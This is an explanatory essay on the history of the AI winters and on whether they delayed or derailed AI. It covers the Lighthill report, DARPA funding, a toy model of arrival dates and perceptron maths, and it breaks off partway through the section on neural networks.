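# Did AI winters delay AI or derail it?

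## What happened in the AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding for and interest in artificial intelligence (AI) research fall sharply after disappointed expectations. Most accounts describe two, one in the mid-1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems, also fell out of favour twice, at different times from these winters. The collapses differed considerably in depth and in whom they hurt. Historians disagree about whether the first winter was widespread.

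### Two approaches to AI

Symbolic AI, one of two rival approaches that AI researchers have long pursued, dominated the field from the late 1960s to the 1980s. In this approach, a programmer writes down facts and rules of inference in explicit symbols, and the program combines them to reach a conclusion. In the 1980s, companies sold symbolic programs called expert systems, whose rules engineers had drawn from interviews with human specialists.

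A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections, called weights, from examples instead of following rules written by people. An early one was the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s with US military money. *Between the Booms*, an article in Communications of the ACM by the historian of computing Thomas Haigh, describes how the machine's crude 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. During training, the machine strengthened some weights and weakened others to make its outputs fit the sample images better. "Perceptron" now usually means a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. Modern networks have many layers, hence the name "deep learning".

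A network's training data is the set of examples it learns from. Compute is the amount of calculation available for or used in training. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Large networks need a lot of both, so much of the argument about the winters depends on when data and compute became cheap.

The distant goal is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, but researchers had this ambition before the term existed. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes two founders of the field, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They also expected machines, "in a visible future", to handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their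 minds. Such big promises attracted Pentagon money and made the later disappointment worse.

### Where the phrase came from

The term "AI winter" began as a half-joking forecast. In 1984, during an AI boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas, where Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel by describing a worst case. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) printed the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. McDermott asked the audience to suppose that five years later the Pentagon's big AI programme had collapsed, Japan's had produced nothing, every startup had failed, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He added that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", and that someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" was what happens when the money for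 nuclear weapons runs out. The joke referred to a scientific debate of the time over whether soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet.

Drew McDermott thought even a mild version of the AI winter he had warned of was unlikely. His Yale colleague Roger Schank was gloomier. Large firms were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and Schank expected the firms' presidents to complain to senior defence officials when the results disappointed. Ron Ohlander, representing the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would hold steady or rise. Some retellings wrongly credit Drew McDermott's warning to another panelist, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support.

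Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that by the end of the 1980s the collapse was unfolding just as Drew McDermott had described in his worst case. Other writers then applied the term "AI winter" to the 1970s as well.

### A short chronology

| Years | What declined | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Machine translation in the US | Funding dries up after a damning report by a government-sponsored scientific panel |
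| Late 1960s to mid-1980s | Neural networks | Most AI researchers abandon them after a critique of perceptrons; interest revives from 1986 |
| About 1974 to 1980, in Britain to 1983 | AI in general (the "first winter") | US and British funders cut back |
| Late 1980s to the mid-1990s or later | AI in general (the "second winter") | The expert systems market collapses and US military funders turn elsewhere |
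| Mid-1990s to about 2012 | Neural networks | A burst of enthusiasm fades, and the method stays marginal until a network wins an image recognition contest in 2012 |

The declines of neural networks did not coincide with the general AI winters. Most AI researchers gave up on neural networks at the end of the 1960s, while the Pentagon was still paying generously for symbolic AI. Neural networks came back in 1986, the year attendance at AI conferences peaked, and gained ground during the bust that followed. Haigh writes that they were new and exciting to computer scientists of the mid-1990s, when AI conferences were still shrinking. Neural networks then stayed on the margins through the 2000s, while conference attendance recovered.

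A general shortage of AI money therefore cannot by itself explain why researchers dropped neural networks or why they returned to them. Most of the money lost in the general winters had supported the rival approach.

### Britain and the Lighthill report

The best-documented cut of the 1970s is the British one. The Science Research Council was the main funder of British university science, as the Stanford AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, so its opinion of a field mattered a great deal. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to survey AI, and published his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in 1973. Lighthill wrote in it that he was offering a lay person's view after two months of reading, talking and writing letters. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers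 and found that he spent 39 full days on the job and charged £491.40.

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of two of them, work on automation and computer studies of the brain and nervous system. He dismissed the third, a "bridge" that consisted chiefly of building general-purpose robots and was supposed to join the other two into a science of machine intelligence. One of his reasons was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a solution step by step has several options at each step, so the number of paths multiplies until no machine can examine them all. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was rapidly cancelling out "any advantages from increase in computer power". If he was right, faster machines alone would not have made the search methods of 1973 work.

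It is less clear how independent the report was. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) connects this with the council's worries about cost. Haigh goes further, saying the council wanted grounds to withdraw money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Howe (2007), who led the Edinburgh department from 1977 to 1996, recalls that its senior staff were quarrelling and that the council had heard about it. These explanations are compatible. If they are right, AI's most famous funding cut was in good part a decision about one laboratory.

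British AI still suffered. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among the British academic establishment that lasted a decade, and calls it the AI winter. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, count only four academic staff in the Edinburgh department by 1979. Neither history gives a comparable figure for 1973, so the size of the fall is uncertain. After the government launched its Alvey programme for advanced computing in 1983, the staff grew from four to fifteen.

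Work went on in between, so the common statement that Lighthill's report ended AI research in Britain is too strong. Edinburgh reorganised its quarrelling units into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974, with a separate unit for Michie, and the new department began teaching undergraduates that academic year. By 1982 it had a joint degree with linguistics. David Warren developed the Edinburgh version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which later influenced Japan's national computing project. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, completed his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1977. Lighthill, who had an obvious interest in saying so, claimed in a 1982 letter, which Agar quotes, that the shake-up after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

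### What American agencies cut

In the United States, most of the money came from one military agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA). The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that ARPA chose well-connected groups and funded them without formal competitive review, and that Project MAC, a programme at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. This arrangement suited laboratories while it lasted, but left them with few other supporters if ARPA changed its mind.

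The agency did change its mind in the early 1970s. The figure repeated in histories comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes as saying that some groups had contracts of two million dollars a year cut "to almost nothing". This is one insider's recollection from a 1993 book, and it describes particular contracts, so it is limited evidence about national spending. Moravec blamed his colleagues, who he said had promised too much in their first proposals and then promised more in the next round because they felt unable to promise less.

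Disappointment with AI was only part of the reason funding tightened. By 1973 Congress, uneasy during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, had barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. Responsibility for basic research moved increasingly to the civilian National Science Foundation, and DARPA attached more conditions to its own grants. The restriction would have limited open-ended AI research even if the programs had worked well.

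### Was there a first winter?

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the standard account, in which logic-based methods could not handle the complexity of real problems and a first winter followed, marked by the Lighthill report and lasting from the mid-1970s to 1980. Haigh rejects this account in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

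The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print through the 1970s, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories with DARPA contracts may have suffered. But he argues that people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as the whole field's.

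The membership figures show that the AI community did not shrink. They are weaker evidence about funding, because people could subscribe to a newsletter without having a research contract. SIGART grew between five and six times from 1969 to 1978, but some of that growth may simply reflect the growth of computing. Haigh reports elsewhere that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 a decade later, roughly a sixfold rise. However, the ACM itself grew slowly, which is evidence against a large effect.

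It also matters which laboratories lost their contracts, because a few hundred new enthusiasts at smaller universities could not replace a well-equipped robotics laboratory. Haigh lists the field's dependence on large, expensive computers among the reasons it was so vulnerable to changes in government agencies' priorities. If an AI winter is a fall in both funding and interest, the 1970s qualify only in part. Funding fell sharply in Britain and at a handful of American sites. Interest fell among British academics but kept rising nearly everywhere else that anyone has counted.

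Lighthill's influence abroad is the weakest part of the standard account. Howe thinks his report also damaged confidence in the United States, though to a lesser extent. Haigh finds it unclear whether an attack on one Scottish laboratory set off an international collapse. The restriction on military research is enough to explain much of the American cut.

### The bust of the late 1980s

Haigh calls the second winter the real one. AI had much more funding to lose by then than before the first. Garvey lists the public programmes of the boom: $500 million for Japan's Fifth Generation project, $1 billion over ten years for DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, $1.5 billion over five years for a European programme and $500 million for Britain's Alvey programme. Senator puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone.

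Then the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, because the systems cost too much to maintain and failed outside their narrow specialities. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, and the agency's leaders later redirected computer research toward high-performance numerical computing. Reagan-era budget cuts contributed. Combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010 references to AI in print had fallen to less than a third of their peak rate. Between 1995 and 2010, no one won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work in AI.

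These figures track attention more closely than funding. Haigh reports that grants became harder to get, which affected graduate students and postdocs, but gives no total for the loss. Sources also disagree about when the winter ended. Senator puts the end in the mid-1990s, while Haigh describes a slump of two decades, which fits the conference figures better.

Universities barely retreated from AI. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses vanished or that established professors left for other areas in large numbers. In 1968 the ACM had recommended AI only as an advanced elective, but its 1991 model curriculum, written with the IEEE Computer Society, made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for every student, though with just nine hours of lectures. The term "winter" describes the American and British experience, which is nearly all that historians writing in English have studied. In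 South Korea, both funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Research also continued under other names, as Drew McDermott had half-jokingly predicted. Companies relabelled rule-based programs "business logic". Neural network researchers preferred "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", partly because the AI label had become an embarrassment and partly because adherents of symbolic AI still ran the main AI societies. A group at IBM that did not think of its work as AI used statistics of word sequences to teach computers to transcribe speech, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in parsing language. Some of the apparent collapse in AI was therefore a decline in the use of the term, though researchers did lose grants and companies did fail.

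AI has clearly recovered from the winters, but people disagree about what its recovery shows. One view is that the winters only delayed progress that was bound to come once computing power and data had caught up. The other is that the outcome depended on decisions that funders and researchers could have made differently. If it did, people might still be able to stop AI or change its direction.

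## Delay, derailment and change of route defined

The delay reading is that the winters only postponed AI, and the derailment reading is that AI's course depends on social choices. They differ on what would have happened if funders and researchers had chosen differently. Few people argue for either reading in full. Writers who debate whether AI is inevitable often don't discuss the winters, and each tends to defend one or two steps of an argument while other writers supply the rest.

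### The delay reading

The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI capability needs enough compute, enough data and good enough ideas. It cannot arrive until all three are in place.
2. Compute and data grew at a pace that hardly depended on whether AI was in fashion.
3. Ideas were ready before compute and data were, or researchers could finish them in time once interest returned.
4. Once a method becomes cheap and useful enough, someone somewhere will take it up.

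*Conclusion:* the winters changed at most the date at which the capabilities arrived.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that compute and data are the binding constraint. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage determines when a result arrives, so more of any other input would not make the result arrive sooner.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil comes closest to holding all of this in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He grants that a critique published in 1969 ended most funding for neural networks, and that the approach took decades to return. But he thinks networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than was practical anyway. By his figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, grew about 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. He compares neural networks with Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which had to wait for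 lighter and stronger materials. In the earlier *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he complained that many people still thought the AI winter had been the end of AI.

Hardly anyone read Leonardo's notebooks for centuries, and engineers invented the aeroplane without them. If Kurzweil's comparison between Leonardo's work and neural networks holds, AI did not need its pioneers, which is more than Kurzweil concludes. But an analogy cannot show that the comparison holds. Kurzweil's other support for premise 3 is his memory of visiting Rosenblatt in 1964. He recalls Rosenblatt explaining that extra layers would cure the perceptron's weaknesses, though Rosenblatt had not yet tried it. This is one person's recollection, written sixty years later, and even if it is accurate, it does not show that Rosenblatt knew how to train the extra layers.

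Kurzweil asserts premise 2 outright in *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners. He says the growth rate of computing "is not affected by anything that's happening", including wars, because each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) cite economists who found something close to the opposite. Across many industries, the results from a given amount of research may be halving about every 13 years. If so, computing can keep growing at a steady rate only if people decide to spend more and more on research. Premise 2 could still be true, because the money could have come from people with no interest in AI. But whether it is true depends on who paid for better computers, which a graph of computing growth doesn't show.

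The economist David Friedman states premise 4 most plainly, in *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (Cato Unbound, 2018). He argues that a useful technology needs acceptance somewhere, not everywhere, and that the world has many countries with different politics and prejudices. The argument works best for technologies that a small country or firm can afford. In the 1970s only a handful of laboratories could do expensive AI research, so there were few places where it could continue.

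#### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) offers a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funders can decide which capabilities come sooner, but the neglected ones come too, either by an indirect route or because instruments and understanding improve until "even a tiny effort" is enough.

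Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would reach it. Or it might require a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. A believer in derailment thinks AI could have been such a case.

The conjecture supports the delay reading less than it seems to. It sets no dates, so it is as compatible with a winter of five centuries as with one of five years. It also does not imply that people will use a capability once they have it. Bostrom accepts that, in a rerun of history, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or a slow trickle of invention might have taken its place. He does not share Kurzweil's faith in growth curves. In the opening of *Superintelligence*, his later book on machine intelligence, he mentions the historical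 pattern of ever faster growth but says he puts little weight on it. The conjecture is about technology in general, and he does not derive it from the AI winters.

### The derailment reading

The rival argument also has four premises:

1. AI research needs money, people and a reputation for being worth pursuing, and outsiders largely decide whether it gets them.
2. In the winters those outsiders withdrew support, and they could have withdrawn more of it, or for longer.
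3. If they had, today's capabilities would not exist, or quite different ones would.
4. AI depends on such decisions now as it did then.

*Conclusion:* AI's course could have stopped or gone elsewhere, and still could.

The history of the cuts supports premise 1 and a good part of premise 2. A quarrel in one department helped cause Britain's most famous cut, and Congress's unease about the military in universities helped cause part of the American one. Neither cut had to happen when it did. Premise 3 is the one rejected by people who think the winters delayed AI rather than derailed it. It concerns decisions that nobody made, so grant records cannot settle it.

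Morrison (2025), a novelist writing in the online magazine UnHerd, is one of the few people to argue from the winters that AI can be stopped. He lists technologies that people gave up or restricted, from electric taxis to thalidomide, adds the two AI winters, and concludes that society can set AI aside again. His history is shaky, since he dates the second winter to roughly 1998 to 2005, a decade after the market for expert systems collapsed. He also wrote in August 2025 that large language models had reached a dead end, but they have improved greatly since.

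The larger problem is that his list mixes technologies that people banned because they were harmful with technologies that people dropped because they worked badly. The AI winters belong mostly in the second group, so they don't show that funders would stop paying for AI that worked well.

More careful critics of inevitability don't rely on the winters. The journalist Garrison Lovely never mentions them in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025). Lovely instead cites examples from other fields, such as the restrictions biologists placed on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and the roughly three dozen national nuclear weapons programmes, most of which governments abandoned. Lovely also quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who is not sure when, or even if, anyone would have built an atomic bomb had the United States not done so during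 the Second World War.

Lovely's claim is narrower than the headline. Lovely argues that the date of AGI is open, but leaves the final outcome undecided, conceding that if humanity lasts for many millennia, nobody can know that it won't eventually build AGI. Lovely insists, however, that five, 20 and 100 years are very different waits, and that people have more control over which one they get than the industry admits.

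The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, treats the claim that AGI is inevitable as a sales pitch. It argues that talk of imminent AGI attracts investment and gives governments an excuse not to intervene, because if one company doesn't build it another will. The institute also discusses DARPA's billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative, from the years around the second winter, and concludes that progress then, as now, depended more on scaling up computing power and data than on scientific breakthroughs. This is a problem for the derailment reading and is very close to premise 3 of the delay reading, although the institute opposes the delay reading's conclusion.

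The same programme is also evidence against the "someone somewhere" premise. Anxiety about Japan helped to launch the programme, and Europe and Britain were spending heavily at the same time. This international rivalry, which is supposed to make a technology unstoppable, did not prevent the bust once results disappointed.

#### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini sort the debate about AGI into two camps, each with a strong and a weak form. Transformationalists think continued AI development will transform society, and skeptics doubt it. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the transformation is certain, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but fit different curves to the data. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead.

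The camps disagree about whether intelligence without biology is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up. Science cannot answer any of these questions at present. The last bears directly on the view that AI winters delayed AI, because if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates, and an AI field waiting for better computers may never get them.

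These camps do not match the two readings of the winters. A person can expect AGI to transform the world and still believe that governments could prevent it, as people who campaign for a halt roughly do. Some philosophers think machine intelligence is impossible, and on that view the winters could neither delay AGI nor derail it.

Fisher and Severini, who do not discuss the winters, argue that if AGI does become inevitable, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. Premise 4 of the delay reading may therefore be truer now than it was in 1975, simply because more people with money accept it.

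### Contingency of date, method and outcome

Both readings make claims about contingency, the degree to which an outcome would have differed had earlier events or choices differed. *Historical Contingency* (1997), by the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, treats this as sensitivity to earlier conditions. An outcome is contingent if small changes beforehand would have produced a different one, and necessary if it would have followed from a wide range of starting points. Contingency is a matter of degree and doesn't depend on whether events have causes. For example, a ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its resting place is necessary. The resting place of a ball released on a ridge is contingent because a slight nudge can determine which side it rolls down, even though the same physics governs both balls.

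In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), about whether evolution would take the same course twice, the philosopher of biology John Beatty distinguishes two senses of "contingent" that tend to be confused. In the first, unpredictability, an outcome is contingent if the same starting point could have led to something else. In the second, dependence on the past, an outcome is contingent *upon* an earlier event if it would not have occurred without that event.

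To show that the winters derailed AI, one has to show that its later success depended on what happened in them. It would be easy to show that the winters were full of accidents, but that isn't enough. For instance, the Science Research Council might have asked someone other than Lighthill for a report. That makes the report unpredictable, but it doesn't show that AI's later success depended on it. In a similar example from Bostrom, nobody may be able to say where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, although everyone knows where she will be after five.

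How contingent something looks also depends on how one describes it. That a particular network won a particular image recognition contest in 2012 could easily have been otherwise. That computers would at some time learn to recognise objects in photographs is a much safer bet. Much of the disagreement about the winters goes away once people say which of these they are talking about:

- **Date.** Would the capability have arrived earlier or later?
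- **Method.** Would it have arrived through neural networks, or through something else?
- **Outcome.** Would it have arrived at all?

The delay reading is only the claim that the outcome could not have been different. Its strong form adds that the winters did not even change when it came about. The derailment reading can support hopes of stopping AI only if the outcome could have been different.

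A change of route falls between delay and derailment. The collapse alters which methods and institutions succeed, without settling whether anyone reaches the goal. Statistical methods displaced hand-written rules in language processing around 1992, in the middle of the second winter, which looks like a change of this kind. But the slump may not have caused it, because cheap computing also helps some methods far more than others. In an example from Kurzweil's book, a theorem-proving program with ten axioms to choose from at each of twenty steps has 10^20 possible sequences to check. At one sequence per operation, a computer of 1959 would have needed about 32 million years to check them all, and a cloud machine of 2023 would need about four seconds. If the proof takes forty steps, the modern machine needs some 12 trillion years.

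This is the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. Methods that learn from examples gain much more from extra computing than such searches do. If that advantage was always going to be decisive, hardware determined which methods prevailed, and the winters merely happened at the same time.

### A model with three dates

A toy model makes the strong delay reading precise. Suppose a capability arrives at the latest of three dates:

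*arrival = the latest of (compute suffices, data suffice, ideas suffice)*

Suppose compute and data both become sufficient at the start of 2009, and the ideas would be ready at the start of 1975 if researchers worked at full effort. Suppose also that a winter cuts research to a tenth of full effort from the start of 1969 to the start of 1984.

When the winter begins, the ideas need six more years of full-effort work. Fifteen years at a tenth of the pace complete one and a half of those years. That leaves four and a half years' work in 1984, so the ideas are ready in mid-1988. The winter has delayed them by thirteen and a half years, but the capability still arrives in 2009, when the hardware is ready. The gap between the ideas and the hardware is twenty and a half years instead of thirty-four.

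Each year of this winter delays the work by nine-tenths of a year, so the winter would have to last nearly 38 years, until late 2006, before it moved the final date. Even a winter that never ended would only push arrival back to 2029, because a tenth of full effort completes six years' work in sixty. Any effort above zero eventually completes the work, so the model cannot produce a derailment, and anyone who reasons this way has assumed that AI would eventually arrive.

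The result also depends on the dates. If compute and data had sufficed in 1980, the same winter would have moved arrival from 1980 to mid-1988. Lovely makes a similar claim in The Guardian about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Lovely says the computing power to train it had existed for more than a decade, but people did not know whether it was worth doing. If so, ideas and conviction were the binding constraint, at least for that system. However, the claim covers only compute, and GPT-2's network design dates only from 2017.

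Two changes to the model matter more than the choice of dates.

*Research effort also drives compute.* Suppose a fifth of the yearly improvement in computing depends on demand from AI researchers. During the winter that fifth falls to a tenth of its normal size, so computing improves at 82% of its usual rate. Over fifteen years it loses 2.7 years' worth of progress and is not sufficient until late 2011. Because computing is the last input to arrive, its whole delay now carries over to the final date. If all the improvement depended on that demand, the final date would slip to mid-2022.

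*A community that shrinks too far loses its knowledge.* People retire, students learn other methods, and nobody can get the old programs to run. Suppose the remaining researchers still do a tenth of a year's work each year, but the field loses a fifth of a year's work over the same period. If the winter ends after fifteen years, seven and a half years' work remains and the ideas are ready in mid-1991, still well before 2009. But if the winter never ends, neither the ideas nor the capability ever arrives.

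| Case | Ideas suffice | Compute suffices | Capability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No winter | 1975 | 2009 | 2009 |
| Fifteen-year winter | mid-1988 | 2009 | 2009 |
| Permanent winter at a tenth of full effort | 2029 | 2009 | 2029 |
| Fifteen-year winter, a fifth of computing progress depends on AI | mid-1988 | late 2011 | late 2011 |
| Fifteen-year winter with loss of knowledge | mid-1991 | 2009 | 2009 |
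| Permanent winter with loss of knowledge | never | 2009 | never |

All the numbers in the table are invented, including the fifth in each of the two changes. The table shows that the two changes pose different problems for the delay reading. Feedback from research to computing makes the date contingent, while loss of knowledge makes the outcome contingent, but only if the decline lasts long enough and nobody restarts the work.

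### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different expectations about what historians should find when interest in an abandoned method returns.

| Evidence | Delay reading expects | Derailment reading expects |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of catch-up | Fast results, as people try old ideas on much better machines | Slow recovery, as people first rebuild skills and laboratories |
| Rediscovery | Several groups find the same method independently | One line of teachers and students carries it |
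| Key people | Others would have filled the gap | The work ends if a handful leave |
| Full effort before compute and data suffice | Little to show for it | The capability comes early |

If the winters changed AI's route, one method should catch up quickly while its old rivals do not, even those that were once just as promising.

None of these tests is conclusive. Fast catch-up is expected after an overhang, a stock of unused inputs such as cheap compute that allows rapid progress once work resumes. But it doesn't show that anyone was bound to resume work. Someone who thinks AI was derailed can accept that neural networks recovered quickly and still attribute the restart to luck. Rediscovery is better evidence on that point if the discoverers were independent, but it counts for less if they had read the same book.

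Dependence on a few people is the hardest to judge. A small group that kept working on a method might look indispensable only because nobody else had a reason to work on it.

### Electric cars, supersonic flight and human cloning

Other technologies that people dropped can show whether the definitions sort cases sensibly. They also illustrate how much depends on when one looks.

Electric cars fit the delay reading best. Morrison describes a fleet of battery-powered taxis that appeared in London in 1897, with batteries that station crews could swap in minutes. The operators scrapped the fleet within two years because the cabs were expensive, unreliable and slower than horses. By Morrison's own account, electric cabs returned to London in 2019, so they are a weak example of a technology abandoned for good. The International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million electric car sales in 2024,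 over a fifth of all new cars. For most of the intervening century, electric cars were limited by their batteries. The lithium-ion battery removed that limit, and it matured largely in portable electronics, whose makers were not trying to revive the electric car. This illustrates premise 2 of the delay reading in another industry. Governments then sped up the return of electric cars with subsidies and emissions rules.

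Supersonic passenger flight is harder to classify. British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, three years after a fatal crash, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since. The obstacles were cost and noise rules that kept Concorde from supersonic speed over land, not science, since it had already flown for decades. In 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft, and President Trump ordered regulators to lift the US ban on supersonic flight over land. As of 2026, this is either a derailment or a delay of 23 years so far. It may also not be a counterexample to Bostrom's conjecture, which covers only "important basic capabilities", since crossing an ocean a few hours faster may not qualify as one.

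Human reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person, is the best candidate for a derailment. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, the media scholar Dave Karpf found that the technology magazine WIRED repeatedly called human cloning inevitable between 1997 and 2002. The February 2001 cover said a human would be cloned within 12 months. In 2026 there is still no confirmed case, although Lovely writes in The Guardian that the procedure has been technically possible for over a decade.

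Karpf's explanation is practical. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. Scientists who went ahead in secret would have had to deceive their universities and risk their careers on something that might well fail, since cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A lone genius could not have done it, because the work requires laboratories, equipment and colleagues to check for errors. Friedman's "somewhere" never turned up, even though wealthy people were willing to pay.

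The cloning example may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, if human cloning is possible, people have the capability and have declined to use it, which Bostrom's conjecture explicitly allows. Second, the temptation was small. Karpf himself says the case for cloning people was never compelling on its merits and that biomedical research moved on to gene editing and gene therapies, which sounds more like a change of route.

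AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, in which people held back from a technology despite strong incentives to pursue it. By that standard, Concorde hardly counts because it made little commercial sense, cloning counts only weakly, and electric taxis in 1899 don't count at all. The AI winters would not be strong cases either, because funders in 1974 and 1988 were turning down what looked like a poor investment. Their decisions are weak evidence about whether anyone would turn down a good one.

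### Why a winter always ends

The word "winter" creates a selection problem because people use it for declines that were followed by a recovery. Had AI never recovered, historians would class it with airships as a failed technology, and nobody would ask whether winters had delayed it. It is therefore partly true by definition that every past AI winter ended in a recovery, and we can't infer from this that declining technologies usually recover.

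Lists of abandoned technologies have the opposite fault, because they leave out whatever has already returned. A list compiled in 1960 could reasonably have included the electric car, which has since returned. Statisticians call this problem censoring. A study that ends before an event happens can't show whether the event is late or will never happen. In the toy model's permanent winter, with effort at a tenth of its full level, compute and data have been sufficient for 17 years by 2026, but the capability doesn't arrive until 2029. An observer in 2026 would see what looked like a derailment.

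A fairer test would list technologies when people gave up on them, before anyone knew whether they would recover, and then count how many came back and how long they took. Recent cases would still be undecided for decades. A single case is therefore better judged by its mechanism, meaning which input was missing, who was supplying it and why, and whether enough people still knew how to use it when it arrived.

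## The perceptron critique and the abandonment of neural networks

Neural networks are a good case for judging a collapse by its mechanism. Two of the three main American groups working on them had stopped by about 1966, and the third continued after the publication of *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book to which the abandonment of neural networks in the 1960s is usually attributed. The book, by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, is a mathematical study of what networks like Rosenblatt's can and cannot do. *The Perceptron*, an explainer from the Indian Institute of Science, attributes the first AI winter and reduced funding for neural networks to their critique.

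### How a perceptron computes and learns

The output unit of a perceptron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, the output is 1 if

*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ*

and 0 otherwise. The machine learns by correcting mistakes. If the output is 0 and should have been 1, the machine raises the weight of every input that was on. If the output is 1 and should have been 0, it lowers those weights. After a right answer it changes nothing. The full rule also adjusts the threshold, but a small example works without that.

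Suppose the threshold is 0.5, both weights start at 0, each correction changes a weight by 1, and the task is "or", so the output should be 1 when at least one input is on. The trainer shows (1, 0). The sum is 0, so the answer is wrong, and w₁ rises to 1. The trainer then shows (0, 1). The answer is wrong again, and w₂ rises to 1. From then on every answer is right. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that if some setting of the weights solves the task, the procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections.

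The Mark I had a stage of 512 "association units" between its camera and its outputs, according to Olazaran (1991), *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis based on documents and interviews. Each unit received fixed connections from at most 40 of the camera's 400 cells. Only the connections from the association units to the outputs changed during learning.

Rosenblatt's sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, presented a simulated perceptron to the press in 1958. After 30 to 40 examples, the program correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of its field in 97 of 100 trials. Rosenblatt told the New York Times that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. But the program had not learned what a square was. It treated two pictures as similar if they lit up mostly the same cells, so it treated a square on the left and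 a square on the right as unrelated. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limitation in his technical papers, beginning that year.

### One layer fails at exclusive-or, two succeed

Exclusive-or is the function whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single unit connected directly to the inputs would have to satisfy four conditions:

- (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
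- (0, 1) must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no learning rule can find them. In the example above, the machine would learn "or" after two corrections, get (1, 1) wrong, lower both weights back to 0 and repeat the cycle forever.

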